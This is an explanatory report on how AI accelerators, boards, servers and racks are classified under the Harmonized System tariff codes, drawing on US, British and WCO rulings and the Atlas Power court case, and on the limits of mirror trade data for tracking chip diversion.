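# Customs classification of AI accelerators and servers, and the limits of mirror trade data

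## How an AI chip shipment becomes a trade statistic

AI accelerators are processors built for the parallel arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, and the best-known kind is the data-center graphics processing unit (GPU). Most accelerators cross at least one border between the factory and the data center, and at each border a trader files a customs declaration that gives the goods a tariff code, a value, a quantity and a partner country. Customs officers use the declarations to charge duty and enforce trade law. Statistical offices total the declarations and publish the results as trade statistics.

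Researchers and journalists now use published trade totals to work out where the most advanced AI chips are, although nobody designed the totals for that purpose. This requires some knowledge of what a customs declaration contains and how much of that information appears in the published figures. The first difficulty is that an accelerator can reach a border in half a dozen physical forms.

### The forms in which accelerators travel

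The smallest form in which an AI accelerator ships is the packaged chip, which holds the processor and its memory in one housing. Even at this level, "one chip" is an imprecise unit, because a package can contain several chips. NVIDIA, the American company that designs the most widely used accelerators, counts 12 chips, including memory, in a single GPU of its current Rubin generation.

A packaged chip can't be used until a manufacturer mounts it on an accelerator board, which adds power parts and connectors. Some boards carry one accelerator, but NVIDIA also sells a baseboard, called HGX, that holds eight, each on its own module. NVIDIA's *Components* describes one version, the HGX B300, in which fast internal connections join the eight GPUs to one another, and eight network adapters on the same board link them to other machines. The baseboard needs a host computer with ordinary processors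 (CPUs) to run it.

Adding that host produces an AI server, which is a complete computer. For example, the *SYS-822GS-NB3RT* from Supermicro, an American server maker, combines an HGX B300 with two Intel CPUs, slots for 32 memory modules, storage drives and six power supplies. It ships in a box 1.28 meters long.

Larger systems come as racks, which are cabinets filled mostly with flat, slide-in computers called compute trays. NVIDIA's *Hardware* describes the DGX GB200 rack, in which each compute tray holds four GPUs and two CPUs and runs its own operating system. The rack holds eighteen of these trays, along with nine trays of switches, power shelves and pipework for liquid cooling. The later GB300 rack has the same arrangement, and NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes its 72 GPUs as functioning as a single unit of compute. That description bears on whether a rack is one machine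 or eighteen for customs purposes. The current Vera Rubin rack also has 72 GPUs. For the same generation, NVIDIA lists a "superchip" with two GPUs and one CPU, which falls between an accelerator board and a finished server.

A shipment of 72 accelerators can arrive at the border as 72 packaged chips, nine baseboards, 18 trays or one rack. The tariff code depends on which form it arrives in.

### The Harmonized System

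Nearly every country takes the first part of its tariff codes from the Harmonized System (HS), a common list maintained by the intergovernmental World Customs Organization. According to the organization's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*, more than 200 countries and economies use the list, and it covers over 98% of the world's merchandise trade.

The World Customs Organization's *Harmonized System* (2024) describes a list of goods with 21 sections, divided into 96 chapters and more than 1,200 headings. The first two digits of a code give the chapter, and the next two give the heading's place within it. Heading 10.01 is the first heading of Chapter 10, cereals, and covers wheat and meslin (a mixture of wheat and rye). The fifth and sixth digits mark subheadings. Code 0303.11 refers to the third heading of Chapter 3, its first subheading, and the first division of that subheading. A zero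 in the fifth or sixth place means there is no further division, so heading 0205.00 is not subdivided. At six digits, the system has over 5,600 groups of goods. Computers fall in Chapter 84, with other machinery, and chips in Chapter 85, with electrical equipment.

The common list stops at six digits. According to UNCTAD's *HS*, countries can make their own distinctions beyond that point for tariffs and other purposes. The United States uses ten digits. If one government created a ten-digit line for AI servers alone, its own statistics would become more precise, but an analyst comparing them with another country's would still have to use the six digits that both share.

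The common digits also change slowly. The World Customs Organization amends the list about every five years, because committees take years to draft the changes and member countries then need time to translate them and pass them into law. The current edition took effect on January 1, 2022, nine months before the United States placed its first general controls on advanced chips. The organization has already posted a 2028 edition on its website.

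### One sale, two declarations

In a hypothetical sale, a company in California sells ten AI servers, each with eight accelerators, to a data-center operator in Malaysia for $400,000 per server. The price is realistic. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that Malaysian customs officers valued 30 servers they seized in October 2026 at about $12.2 million, or roughly $407,000 each.

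The seller or its agent first files an electronic export declaration with the US government. The federal rule on what the declaration must contain, *Electronic Export Information data elements* (eCFR), lists 28 mandatory items and 16 that apply only to certain shipments.

Several fields in the export filing identify the parties to the shipment. The seller gives its name, its tax number and the address the goods ship from. It also names the ultimate consignee, the party abroad who receives the shipment, and classifies it as a direct consumer, government entity, reseller or other. If the seller knows who will use the servers and when that user will get them, it names the user as the consignee. If it is selling to a distributor and does not know the user, it names the distributor. A separate field identifies any forwarding agent who takes possession along the way.

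The seller then names the country of ultimate destination, which is where the goods will be used, processed or stored, as far as the seller knows at the time of export. A seller who knows that the servers will continue to another country in the same form must name that country. The rule calls for special care with eight places through which American goods often pass, including Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates but not Malaysia.

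The seller enters a ten-digit code for the goods and a description in English detailed enough for an official to check the code. The seller then enters the quantity, in the unit the code prescribes, and the shipping weight. If that unit is machines, the quantity here is 10, and the 80 accelerators inside are recorded only if the seller mentions them in the description. The value is the selling price plus the cost of getting the goods to the port of export. Here the price is $4,000,000 and trucking and insurance to the airport cost $20,000, so the seller declares $4,020,000.

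The seller marks the goods as domestic or foreign but does not name the country of manufacture. It also reports a license code and, where one applies, the export control classification number, which identifies the goods' entry in the US control list and has no fixed relation to the tariff code. The rule provides no field for the serial number of a server or GPU, although exporters of used cars must report the vehicle identification number.

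When the servers land, the buyer or its broker files a second declaration, this time with Malaysian customs. It gives much of the same information, including the importer, a national tariff code, a quantity and a value. But import and export statistics treat the partner country and the value differently. International guidelines, which the United Nations trade database UN Comtrade summarizes, recommend that countries record imports by country of origin, meaning where the goods were made, and exports by last known destination. The import value normally includes international freight and insurance.

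Both documents record what a trader declares, and officials can open only some of the boxes to check. The 30 servers seized in Malaysia had come from one Asian country and were about to leave for another without the permit Malaysia requires. According to customs officials cited by Fortune, the paperwork described them as electric components. Any statistic based on that paperwork would have counted the servers as components.

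### What the public sees

The government publishes very little of this detail. The US Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations* explains that the bureau compiles the country's export statistics from the export filings. It publishes the total value and number of units exported under each ten-digit code to each country each month. These totals leave out the names of the seller and buyer, the written description and the control classification. The ten servers add $4.02 million and 10 units to one month's totals for their code and destination, where they are combined with every other machine that shares that code.

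Other governments publish trade data at different levels of detail. Taiwan, where much of the world's AI hardware is first shipped, releases monthly dollar values by product class and destination. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* draws on a figure of this kind. UN Comtrade compiles data from many countries, whose product codes are comparable at the six-digit level.

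For some countries, researchers can also get records of individual shipments, which, unlike monthly totals, can include a product's name. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company registers to look for restricted NVIDIA chips on their way to China. It could count only the chips that a document explicitly mentioned, so it would have missed shipments with vague or false descriptions.

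### Mirror data

Every international sale should appear twice in the world's trade statistics, because the seller's country and the buyer's country each record it. The two records are called mirror data. For example, Malaysia's figure for imports from the United States and the US figure for exports to Malaysia are mirrors of each other. The difference between them is the mirror gap, which statisticians more often call a bilateral asymmetry. The working paper *Asymmetries in international merchandise trade statistics* uses the latter term and examines selected countries in Asia and the Pacific.

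In the simplest version of the invented sale, the California company assembles the servers in the United States and Malaysia accepts the United States as their country of origin, so each country names the other as its partner. Loading, air freight and insurance to Kuala Lumpur cost $80,000.

| | US record: exports to Malaysia | Malaysian record: imports from the US |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 10 | 10 |
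| Selling price | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Transport and insurance to the US airport | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Loading, air freight and insurance to Malaysia | left out | $80,000 |
| Recorded value | $4,020,000 | $4,100,000 |

The mirror gap is $80,000, or about 2% of the American figure, even though both traders reported truthfully and both offices calculated correctly. The larger figure is a cost, insurance and freight (CIF) value, measured on arrival. Export statistics normally use a free-on-board (FOB) value, measured at the exporter's border once the goods are on the carrier. The American figure is a free-alongside-ship (FAS) value, which is slightly lower than FOB because it excludes the cost of loading. The OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) lists the difference between FOB and CIF valuation first among the reasons that two countries' figures disagree, followed by others such as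 timing, mismatched codes and goods that pass through a third country.

### Why people consult these figures for AI chips

The main reason is export control. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended the license requirement to the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with the earlier limits. These restrictions create an incentive for diversion, in which a buyer in a permitted country receives the goods and sends them on to someone who could not buy them directly.

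Nobody knows how much diversion takes place. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses indictments and press investigations to estimate that the computing power smuggled to China through 2025 equaled that of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, an earlier NVIDIA accelerator. Much of the uncertainty is about the share of diversion that is detected, which the group assumed was between 10% and 80%. Customs records are attractive because governments compile them whether or not anyone is caught.

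Company accounts are a poor substitute for customs declarations because they record where sales are invoiced, not where the goods go. Fortune reported in March 2025 that about 18% of NVIDIA's revenue came from customers who used Singapore as a billing location, while only 1 to 2% came from shipments to Singapore.

Malaysia draws the most attention. Under pressure from Washington, it began requiring permits in 2025 for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed license requirements on chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. Two weeks later, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had used serial numbers to trace AI servers reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer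 in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). The US export declaration has no field for serial numbers.

Outsiders who lack a manufacturer's serial numbers turn to mirror data. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the servers that China recorded as imports from Malaysia with those that Malaysia recorded as exports to China. A smuggler who hides goods from one customs office may still declare them to the other, so a gap between the two records can be a sign of smuggling. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI points out, so an importer there has less to hide than the exporter.

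The same records might one day help verify an agreement between states to limit their AI hardware, or merely to declare it. Each state would report its own holdings, and inspectors would want to check those reports against records the state had not written itself, such as its suppliers' export records. If a state declared 10,000 imported accelerators, but its trading partners had recorded sending it servers worth several times what 10,000 accelerators cost, it would need to explain the discrepancy.

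## Which tariff code applies, from bare chip to full rack

Finding AI accelerators in published trade totals requires knowing which tariff codes cover them. None of the six-digit codes that countries share is reserved for AI hardware. Legal rules assign each form in which an accelerator ships to a general category for chips or computers.

The trader or its broker applies those rules and declares a code, which customs officers can reject. A trader who is unsure can ask for a ruling in advance. The United States publishes its rulings, which are the best evidence of how the rules work on real hardware. Each ruling applies only to the goods described in the request, so a ruling on one board can guide the classification of similar boards but doesn't settle it.

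American rulings use ten-digit codes. The first eight digits determine the duty rate, and the last two are used for statistics (Shepherdson, Lee and colleagues, *Recommended Modifications to the Harmonized Tariff Schedule, 2021*, 2021).

### The rules of classification

Six General Rules govern classification wherever the Harmonized System (HS) applies. National customs offices reprint them, as in Bangladesh Customs' *General Rules for the Interpretation of the Harmonized System*. Under Rule 1, the wording of the four-digit headings and the legal notes at the front of each section and chapter determine classification. Section and chapter titles are only for reference.

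Under Rule 2(a), a heading that names an article also covers an incomplete or unfinished version if it already has the "essential character" of the complete one. A bicycle without its saddle, for example, is still classified as a bicycle. The rule also covers an article that arrives in pieces for assembly.

If two headings still seem to fit, the more specific description takes priority under Rule 3. If that doesn't settle it, the component that gives the goods their essential character determines the heading. If that also fails, the heading that comes later in numerical order applies. Rule 6 repeats these steps for the six-digit subheadings within the chosen heading.

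For AI hardware, the legal notes do most of the work. Chapters 84 and 85, which cover computers and chips, both belong to Section XVI of the HS, and Note 2 to that section tells traders what to do with parts. The official American text is in USITC's *Nuclear Reactors, Boilers, Machinery and Mechanical Appliances; Parts Thereof*, the part of the tariff that the US International Trade Commission publishes for Chapter 84. Note 2 works in this order:

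- A part that has a heading of its own in Chapter 84 or 85 goes in that heading, whatever machine it is for. The general headings for parts don't count for this purpose.
- Any other part that is suitable solely or principally for one kind of machine goes with that machine or in the heading for its parts. For computers, the parts heading is 8473, and the subheading is 8473.30.
- Anything left over goes in one of the parts headings as appropriate or, failing that, in a residual heading.

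"Part" has a narrower meaning in customs law than in ordinary speech. A laptop's processor and power supply are both parts in the ordinary sense, but chips and power supplies have their own headings, so neither belongs in 8473.

The World Customs Organization also publishes Explanatory Notes on what each heading covers. They do not bind governments, but Shepherdson and colleagues consider them useful for understanding a heading's scope.

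### Legal definitions of a chip, a computer and a unit

Note 12 to Chapter 85, in USITC's *Electrical Machinery and Equipment and Parts Thereof*, defines four kinds of electronic integrated circuit. A monolithic circuit is a single piece of semiconductor with all its circuit elements formed in and on it. A hybrid circuit combines semiconductor elements with film-type resistors, capacitors or similar elements on one insulating base. A multichip circuit consists of two or more interconnected monolithic circuits that are in practice indivisible, with no other circuit elements. A multi-component circuit adds at least one other component, such as a capacitor or a sensor, but still forms a single body of a kind mounted on a circuit board.

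Goods that meet one of these definitions go in heading 8542. The note gives that heading precedence over every other HS heading except 8523, which covers storage media such as flash memory cards.

The HS term for a computer is an "automatic data processing machine", and computers have heading 8471. Note 6 to Chapter 84 (Note 5 before the 2022 edition of the HS) sets a four-part test. The machine must be capable of:

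1. storing the program and at least the data it immediately needs to run;
2. being freely programmed to meet the user's requirements;
3. performing arithmetical computations that the user specifies;
4. running, without human intervention, a program that requires it to change course by logical decision along the way.

The second condition separates a computer from a machine with a fixed program, such as a pocket calculator. None of the four conditions concerns speed.

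A computer can also consist of separate boxes, which the HS calls units. Under Note 6(C), a box is a unit if it is of a kind used solely or principally in a computer system, can connect to the central processing unit (CPU) directly or through other units, and can exchange data with the system in a form the system can use. A unit that ships on its own goes in heading 8471, the same heading as complete computers. But Note 6(D) excludes printers, monitors, loudspeakers, cameras and network equipment when they ship separately, even if they meet the conditions in Note 6(C). Note 6(E) also excludes machines with a specific function other than data processing.

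These tests are international, and BAZG's *Nuclear reactors, boilers, machinery and mechanical appliances; parts thereof* (2022), the Swiss customs office's version of the same chapter, contains them in nearly identical words.

The line between a unit and an accessory is less exact. Heading 8473 covers accessories as well as parts, but the committee of governments that interprets the HS concluded that the system does not define "accessories". According to the World Customs Organization's *Possible Amendments of the Explanatory Note to Heading 84.71* (2001), the committee also decided that a unit must perform a data processing function, a condition that is not in the three-part test.

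### The codes for one product family

The table applies these rules to the forms in which NVIDIA's accelerators are shipped and to the other equipment in a rack. Each row covers goods that arrive separately.

| Goods as they reach the border | Code | Legal reason | Ordinary goods with the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged processor, including any memory inside the package | 8542.31 | Integrated circuit under Chapter 85 Note 12 | Laptop CPUs, microcontrollers for washing machines |
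| High-bandwidth memory | 8542.32 | Integrated circuit whose function is memory | Memory chips for phones and PCs |
| Accelerator board without a CPU | 8473.30 or 8471.80 | Computer part under Section XVI Note 2(b), or unit under Chapter 84 Note 6(C) | 8473.30: laptop memory modules, motherboards without a CPU; 8471.80: sound and video cards |
| Compute tray, AI server or full rack | 8471.50 | Passes the four-part test, but lacks the input and output units that 8471.41 and 8471.49 require | Gaming PCs, ordinary office servers |
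| Network switch | 8517.62 | Chapter 84 Note 6(D) excludes it from heading 8471 | Home internet routers |
| Disk storage unit | 8471.70 | Unit under Chapter 84 Note 6(C) | External hard drives |
| Power supply | 8504.40 | Has its own heading, so Section XVI Note 2(a) applies | Phone chargers |
| Fan or pump for cooling | 8414 or 8413 | Has its own heading, so Section XVI Note 2(a) applies | Desk fans, fuel pumps |
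| Empty steel cabinet | 9403.10 | Metal furniture | Filing cabinets |

The packaged processor is the easiest to classify. A Rubin GPU combines several chips in one package, so it is a multichip circuit or, if the package also contains capacitors, a multi-component circuit. Both fall under heading 8542. Subheading 8542.31 covers processors and controllers "whether or not combined with memories", so the memory in the package does not change the code. Even if the processor is useful in only one model of server, the precedence rule prevents it from being classified as a computer part.

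High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another for speed. It is classified separately only when it ships by itself, for example from a memory factory in South Korea to a packaging plant in Taiwan. The most specific American category for it covers dynamic memory chips of more than one gigabit. That category includes both high-bandwidth stacks, which hold hundreds of gigabits, and ordinary PC memory chips.

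Stacked memory had a different code two decades ago. In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Package stacked DRAM* (2006), the importer Infineon argued that pairs of memory chips welded together were computer parts. The agency instead chose heading 8543, for electrical apparatus with individual functions. It applied the first step of the parts rule, under which a good with its own heading is classified there even if it is used mainly in computers.

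A memory chip changes code again once a manufacturer solders it to a small circuit board. Wove's *Memory modules suitable for use solely or principally with machines*, a commercial guide to the American tariff, places an 8-gigabyte laptop module in 8473.30. Accelerator boards usually fall under the same subheading in the United States.

### Motherboards with and without a processor

Circuit boards are harder to classify than chips because no heading names them. A board with its components mounted can be classified as a computer, a unit of a computer, or a part of one. Three American rulings on motherboards show how customs officers distinguish among these categories.

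The most recent ruling is N362742, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026). The importer described a small board carrying an AMD processor that combines a CPU and a GPU, 32 gigabytes of memory, network controllers and power circuits. The board would serve as the central component of computers and servers for gaming, graphics and AI. The agency agreed with the importer that the board was a processing unit under subheading 8471.50, although it had no case or storage drive.

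U.S. Customs and Border Protection had reached the same result in N303818, *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2019), for a server board imported with two Intel Xeon processors and at least 8 gigabytes of memory.

By contrast, N319749, *The tariff classification and country of origin of a motherboard from Taiwan* (2021), concerns a desktop motherboard whose importer planned to add the CPU and memory after arrival. Although the board had its firmware, sockets, network connections and onboard graphics processing, U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified it as a part, under subheading 8473.30.

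The 2021 letter gives no reason for the difference, but a 2002 letter, *The tariff classification of motherboards from Taiwan*, does. In it, U.S. Customs and Border Protection applied Rule 2(a) to boards that had memory and logic chips but an empty CPU socket. The agency found that without the CPU, the boards lacked the essential character of a finished processing unit. A board without a CPU can't run a program, so it can't pass the four-part test even as an unfinished computer.

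The 2019 and 2026 boards had both a CPU and memory, and the 2021 board had neither, so these three rulings alone don't show which of the two determines the classification. The stacked-memory ruling of 2006 cites a 1995 decision in which the agency classified a central processing unit as a computer although it contained no working memory. A motherboard therefore seems to be classified as a part because it lacks a CPU.

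Installing a CPU can move a motherboard from one tariff heading to another. If a factory in Taiwan ships motherboards with empty sockets and the buyer installs the CPUs, the trade appears under 8473.30, but if the factory installs them before shipping, it appears under 8471.50 at a higher value per board.

### Accelerator boards

An accelerator board usually has no CPU, and NVIDIA's HGX baseboard relies on a host computer for one. The motherboard rulings suggest that such a board isn't a computer in its own right, although dependence on another machine does not always weigh against classifying a product as a computer.

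U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Request to reconsider NY N304480 (June 11, 2019)* (2022) concerned a small PC that slots into the back of a display and draws power from the display. The importer, ViewSonic, argued that a device without its own power source was only an accessory. The agency disagreed because the module could still do everything the four-part test requires, and compared it to an ordinary computer that is unplugged. Besides power, the HGX baseboard needs the host's CPU to load programs and hand out work, so it would probably fail the test.

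If the board is a unit, it goes in 8471.80, the subheading for units other than processing, input, output or storage units. Otherwise it is a part or accessory and goes in 8473.30.

The wording of the notes favors 8471.80. An HGX baseboard is of a kind used principally in computers, connects to the CPU, exchanges data with it and performs data processing. Note 6(C) places separately shipped units in heading 8471. An additional U.S. rule, which the agency applied in the ViewSonic case, prevents a heading for parts from prevailing over a more specific one.

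A ruling on an AI accelerator partly supports this reading. In *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022), U.S. Customs and Border Protection considered a rack-mounted chassis from SambaNova, an American AI chip company. The chassis is designed to connect to a host server and speed up AI calculations, and the agency said that a working one would meet the conditions for a unit. But SambaNova was importing it without its two accelerator processors, its memory or its interface cards. The agency found that these omissions made the chassis inoperable and classified it as a part, in 8473.30. The distinction is the same as for motherboards, with AI processors in place of the CPU.

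American practice for complete graphics hardware has gone the other way. In *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025), U.S. Customs and Border Protection put a finished box containing an NVIDIA RTX 5090 graphics processor in 8473.30. The box connects to a desktop or laptop and can run AI workloads, so it seems to meet the same conditions as a working SambaNova chassis. The letter quotes the text of the parts heading but doesn't discuss the test for a unit, so it is weak authority for deciding whether such a product is a part or a unit. The GPU boards for cryptocurrency mining in the *Atlas Power* case before the U.S. Court of International Trade also entered the country under 8473.30.

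Subheading 8471.80 is still a possible alternative. HMRC, the British tax authority, chose it for a plug-in video card in *Information for ruling 600014795* (2026). World of Taxonomy's *HS 2022 847180 in CPC v2.1*, which matches HS codes with a United Nations product list, links it to sound and video cards.

American tariff policy has had to allow for both codes. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation published in the Federal Register, imposed a 25% duty in January 2026 on certain advanced chips and products that contain them. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), it covers codes including 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, but the duty applies only to products that also meet technical thresholds. The thresholds were necessary because each code also includes large quantities of ordinary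 equipment.

A board that carries a CPU as well as accelerators is easier to classify. NVIDIA's superchip, with two GPUs and one CPU, is more like the AMD board in N362742 than an HGX baseboard. If it arrives ready to serve as the center of a computer, 8471.50 is the more likely code.

### Trays, servers and racks

A complete computer with accelerators inside clearly belongs in heading 8471. An AI server passes the four-part test because it stores programs, accepts whatever software its owner installs and runs it unattended. The subheading still has to be determined.

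The international subheadings appear in every national tariff that uses the HS, including the short list on the trade portal Vanuatu Single Window. Subheading 8471.30 is for portable computers of up to 10 kilograms, such as laptops. Three others could apply to a server:

- 8471.41 covers machines with at least a CPU, an input unit and an output unit in the same housing. TariffLens' *8471.41.01* (2026) reproduces the wording. A desktop computer with its screen and controls built in would qualify.
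- 8471.49 covers computers that arrive "in the form of systems".
- 8471.50 covers other processing units, even if their housing also contains one or two of the following: storage units, input units and output units.

For this subheading, the notes to Chapter 84 define a system as a computer with at least a central processing unit, one input unit, such as a keyboard or scanner, and one output unit, such as a display or printer. An AI rack of 18 connected computers may not meet this definition, because it normally has no keyboard or display of its own. Its users send it work over a network from their own computers.

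U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *ADP systems* (2008) applied the definition to a desktop computer that the manufacturer Hon Hai packed with a keyboard, mouse and monitor for retail sale. The agency classified the package as a system in 8471.49 and noted that the computer alone would go in 8471.50. By the same logic, a household PC with its accessories can be a system even though a cabinet of 72 GPUs is not.

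Trays, servers and racks all fall under subheading 8471.50. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) classified both NVIDIA's GB300 rack and the compute trays inside it there.

In separate letters, U.S. Customs and Border Protection has put Dell's PowerEdge R7625, a general-purpose server, and gaming PCs on the same ten-digit line as the rack. Base (2026), a website that compiles American trade data, gives US imports under 8471.50 as about $20.3 billion for January 2026 alone. Base's *HTS 8473.30.11 Printed circuit assemblies Duty Rate & Import Guide* (2026) gives about $9.1 billion for the printed circuit boards within 8473.30. Both figures combine AI hardware with ordinary computers and components.

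### Networking, storage, power and cooling

The switches, power shelves and pipework in a finished rack don't need separate codes when they arrive as part of it. Under Note 4 to Section XVI, a machine made of several components, connected by pipes or cables, that contribute together to one clearly defined function goes in the heading for that function. An AI rack's function is data processing, so its cooling system counts as part of a computer.

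The classification changes when the same equipment arrives separately. Network switches go in 8517.62 because Note 6(D) excludes apparatus for communication in a network from heading 8471. The exclusion plainly covers the switches that link one rack to another, but less obviously covers the switch trays that join the GPUs within a rack, since NVIDIA presents the rack as one unit of compute.

Disk storage units that can connect to a computer and exchange data with it always go in heading 8471, the heading for computers, even if they are not used mainly with computers. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2024) put an entire rack in the storage subheading, 8471.70, because the rack worked as a library of digital tapes, although it also contained servers to control the reading and writing. A rack's code therefore depends on what the rack does. Flash storage can fall outside chapter 84, since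 heading 8523 covers devices that have a connecting socket and flash memory chips on a circuit board.

Power supplies have their own heading, 8504. Wove's *Printed circuit assemblies* reproduces American tariff wording under that heading that names power supplies for computers. Fans and pumps also have their own headings. A heat sink shaped for one model of server has no heading of its own, so it would normally be classified as a computer part under 8473.30.

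A server cabinet can fall outside the machinery chapters. In *The tariff classification and country of origin of computer server cabinets* (2026), U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified empty steel cabinets as metal furniture.

A supplier can change the tariff codes for a rack by changing how it ships the rack. If it ships a disassembled rack as one consignment, Rule 2(a) allows the pieces to enter together as a computer. If it ships the pieces separately and the buyer assembles them, the trays enter under 8471.50, the network switches under 8517.62, the power supplies under 8504.40 and the cabinet as furniture. Removing the accelerator boards from the trays would move most of the value to 8473.30 or 8471.80, but the trays would still be classified as computers because they keep their CPUs.

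## Disputed classifications and differences between countries

Two customs offices can give identical accelerator boards different codes. A board without a CPU isn't a complete computer, so one office may classify it as a part of a computer, in 8473.30, and another as a unit of one, in 8471.80. Judges, customs officers and the World Customs Organization's committee have reached conflicting decisions on boards of this general kind.

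### The Atlas Power case

The closest thing to a court decision on an AI accelerator board concerns a board used for cryptocurrency mining. Miners earn coins by solving mathematical puzzles that validate transactions, and GPUs suit this work because they can run many calculations in parallel. In autumn 2021, Atlas Power, then the largest GPU-based miner in North America, imported four shipments of NVIDIA's CMP 170HX board from China. The board had 8 gigabytes of memory and a GA100 processor, the chip design that NVIDIA also used in its A100 AI accelerator. It had no CPU or display output.

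Atlas declared the boards as computer parts under the American code 8473.30.1180, which at the time carried an extra 25% duty on Chinese goods. In March 2022, the US government reinstated some exemptions from that duty, three of which covered particular kinds of circuit board within the same code. Atlas claimed all three. Customs officers rejected the claim but did not change the code, and Atlas sued in the U.S. Court of International Trade.

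The government's lawyers had admitted in court that the boards belonged in 8473.30.1180, but they later sought to withdraw the admission, according to Trade Law Daily's *Importer Opposes US Bid to Withdraw Admission in Customs Suit on GPUs* (2024). They argued instead for 8543.90.68, a residual category for parts of electrical machines that no other heading covers. Atlas objected that customs officers had never disputed 8473.30.1180. The exemptions applied only to goods in that code, so Atlas would have no case if the boards belonged anywhere else.

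In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026), Judge Lisa Wang agreed with Atlas about the tariff code but refused the exemptions. She had to decide whether the boards were parts or accessories, whether the machines they went into were computers, and whether the boards were used solely or principally with computers.

The tariff doesn't define "part" or "accessory", so Wang used the Merriam-Webster dictionary. *CIT Relies on Merriam-Webster to Classify Crypto Mining Cards* (Bianchi, 2026), a law firm's comment on the case, focuses on that choice. The dictionary defines a part as a constituent member of a machine, and an accessory as something inessential that makes something else more effective. The boards were parts because they could do nothing until they were connected to a machine with a CPU. They also made that machine more effective, so Wang thought they might be accessories as well.

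The two sides argued hardest about Atlas's servers. Under customs law, a computer must be freely programmable, and the government said the servers weren't, because they ran a custom version of Linux that allowed only mining. But the government's own expert witness testified that Atlas could replace the operating system, and that adding the boards wouldn't stop a CPU from running a spreadsheet. Wang found that the servers were computers.

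The boards worked only inside a computer, so their principal use had to be with computers. Because subheading 8473.30 described them, they could not be classified in the residual category.

The boards did not fit the wording of any of the three exemptions. Two covered boards that render images on a screen or improve a computer's graphics performance, and NVIDIA had deliberately disabled the graphics functions of the CMP 170HX. Atlas argued that the exemption for graphics performance should cover accelerators of every kind because it contained the phrase "accelerator modules" in parentheses. Wang read the phrase as an illustration of the words before it. By that reasoning, an AI accelerator that does no graphics work would also fall outside the exemption. The third exemption was for unfinished logic boards. Wang accepted that these were logic boards but considered them finished, since their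 firmware worked on arrival and Atlas had replaced it only to make them run faster.

The weak point in the decision is that Wang never mentions 8471.80 in her analysis, although she wrote that she had considered other classifications and found no alternatives. Heading 8471 covers computers "and units thereof". Wang reasoned that boards that can't function alone are not machines of that heading. This rules them out as complete computers but not as units. A keyboard, for example, is a unit even though it can't function alone. Atlas wanted 8473.30 and the government wanted 8543.90, so neither side had a reason to raise 8471.80.

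### The video card decision of 2000

The World Customs Organization's committee had dealt with almost the same question about 25 years earlier, when Tunisia asked it to classify a video card and a sound card that plug into a computer. The organization's *Classification of a Video Card, Sound Card and Software Therefor* (1999) includes the opinion that the United States sent to the committee. The United States argued that both cards were units, in 8471.80, and that this excluded heading 8473, because a part with its own heading must go in that heading. It added that even if the cards were accessories, heading 8471 described them more specifically.

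The organization's staff found the question harder. Their paper the following year, the World Customs Organization's *Classification of a Video Card, Sound Card and Software Therefor* (2000), set out both readings. The cards seemed to be accessories because they were expansion boards that gave a computer additional functions, but they also met all three conditions for a unit.

The committee chose 8471.80 for both cards in November 2000. According to the minutes in the World Customs Organization's *Report to the Customs Co-operation Council of the Twenty-Sixth Session* (2000), the discussion was brief because the committee had just agreed on how to separate units from accessories. The European Community's delegate favored the residual heading 8543 because he or she thought that converting signals, much like a modem's work, was a function distinct from data processing. The Community abstained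 because its own court was due to rule on a similar question. At the same session, the committee voted 25 to 5 to classify a network card as a unit. Some delegates had called it an accessory because they thought it only increased what the computer could do.

The draft text in the World Customs Organization's *Amendments to the Compendium of Classification Opinions* (2001) describes a video card that converts pictures and sound from a video recorder or camera into digital data. Today it would be called a capture card, not a GPU. A GPU performs calculations, so the decision covers accelerator boards only by analogy.

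In a less noticed but more relevant item in the same minutes, the committee was revising its explanatory note on computers, which gave examples of additions that increase a CPU's processing power. It decided to keep floating point units on the list. Like an AI accelerator, a floating point unit is a processor that does arithmetic for the CPU. One delegate remarked that such processors belonged in heading 8471 if assembled onto a circuit board and in heading 8542 if not. The committee marked the passage for re-examination at its next session, so the minutes don't settle the question. Still, they suggest that its members saw nothing odd in treating a board of arithmetic processors as a unit.

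These decisions and the wording of the legal notes make 8471.80 the better-supported code internationally. British practice is consistent with this. In HMRC's *Information for ruling 600014895* (2026), the tax authority cited the organization's opinion when it classified a video signal card under 8471.80. HMRC's *Information for ruling 600013702* (2025) gives the same code to an "audio accelerator", a plug-in card that lets one system handle up to 2,000 sound tracks with effects added in real time. The audio card is more like an AI accelerator than the video signal card is, because it does processing work as well as passing signals along.

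U.S. practice has varied. In *The tariff classification of a graphics accelerator, software, and interface cards* (1996), U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified a graphics accelerator from Japan under 8471.80. Earlier that year, it had classified a set of video compression boards under 8473.30, and in 1998 it chose 8473.30 again for a Yamaha card that mixes digital audio. HMRC later classified a very similar card under 8471.80.

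### Mining machines, accelerator boxes and locked software

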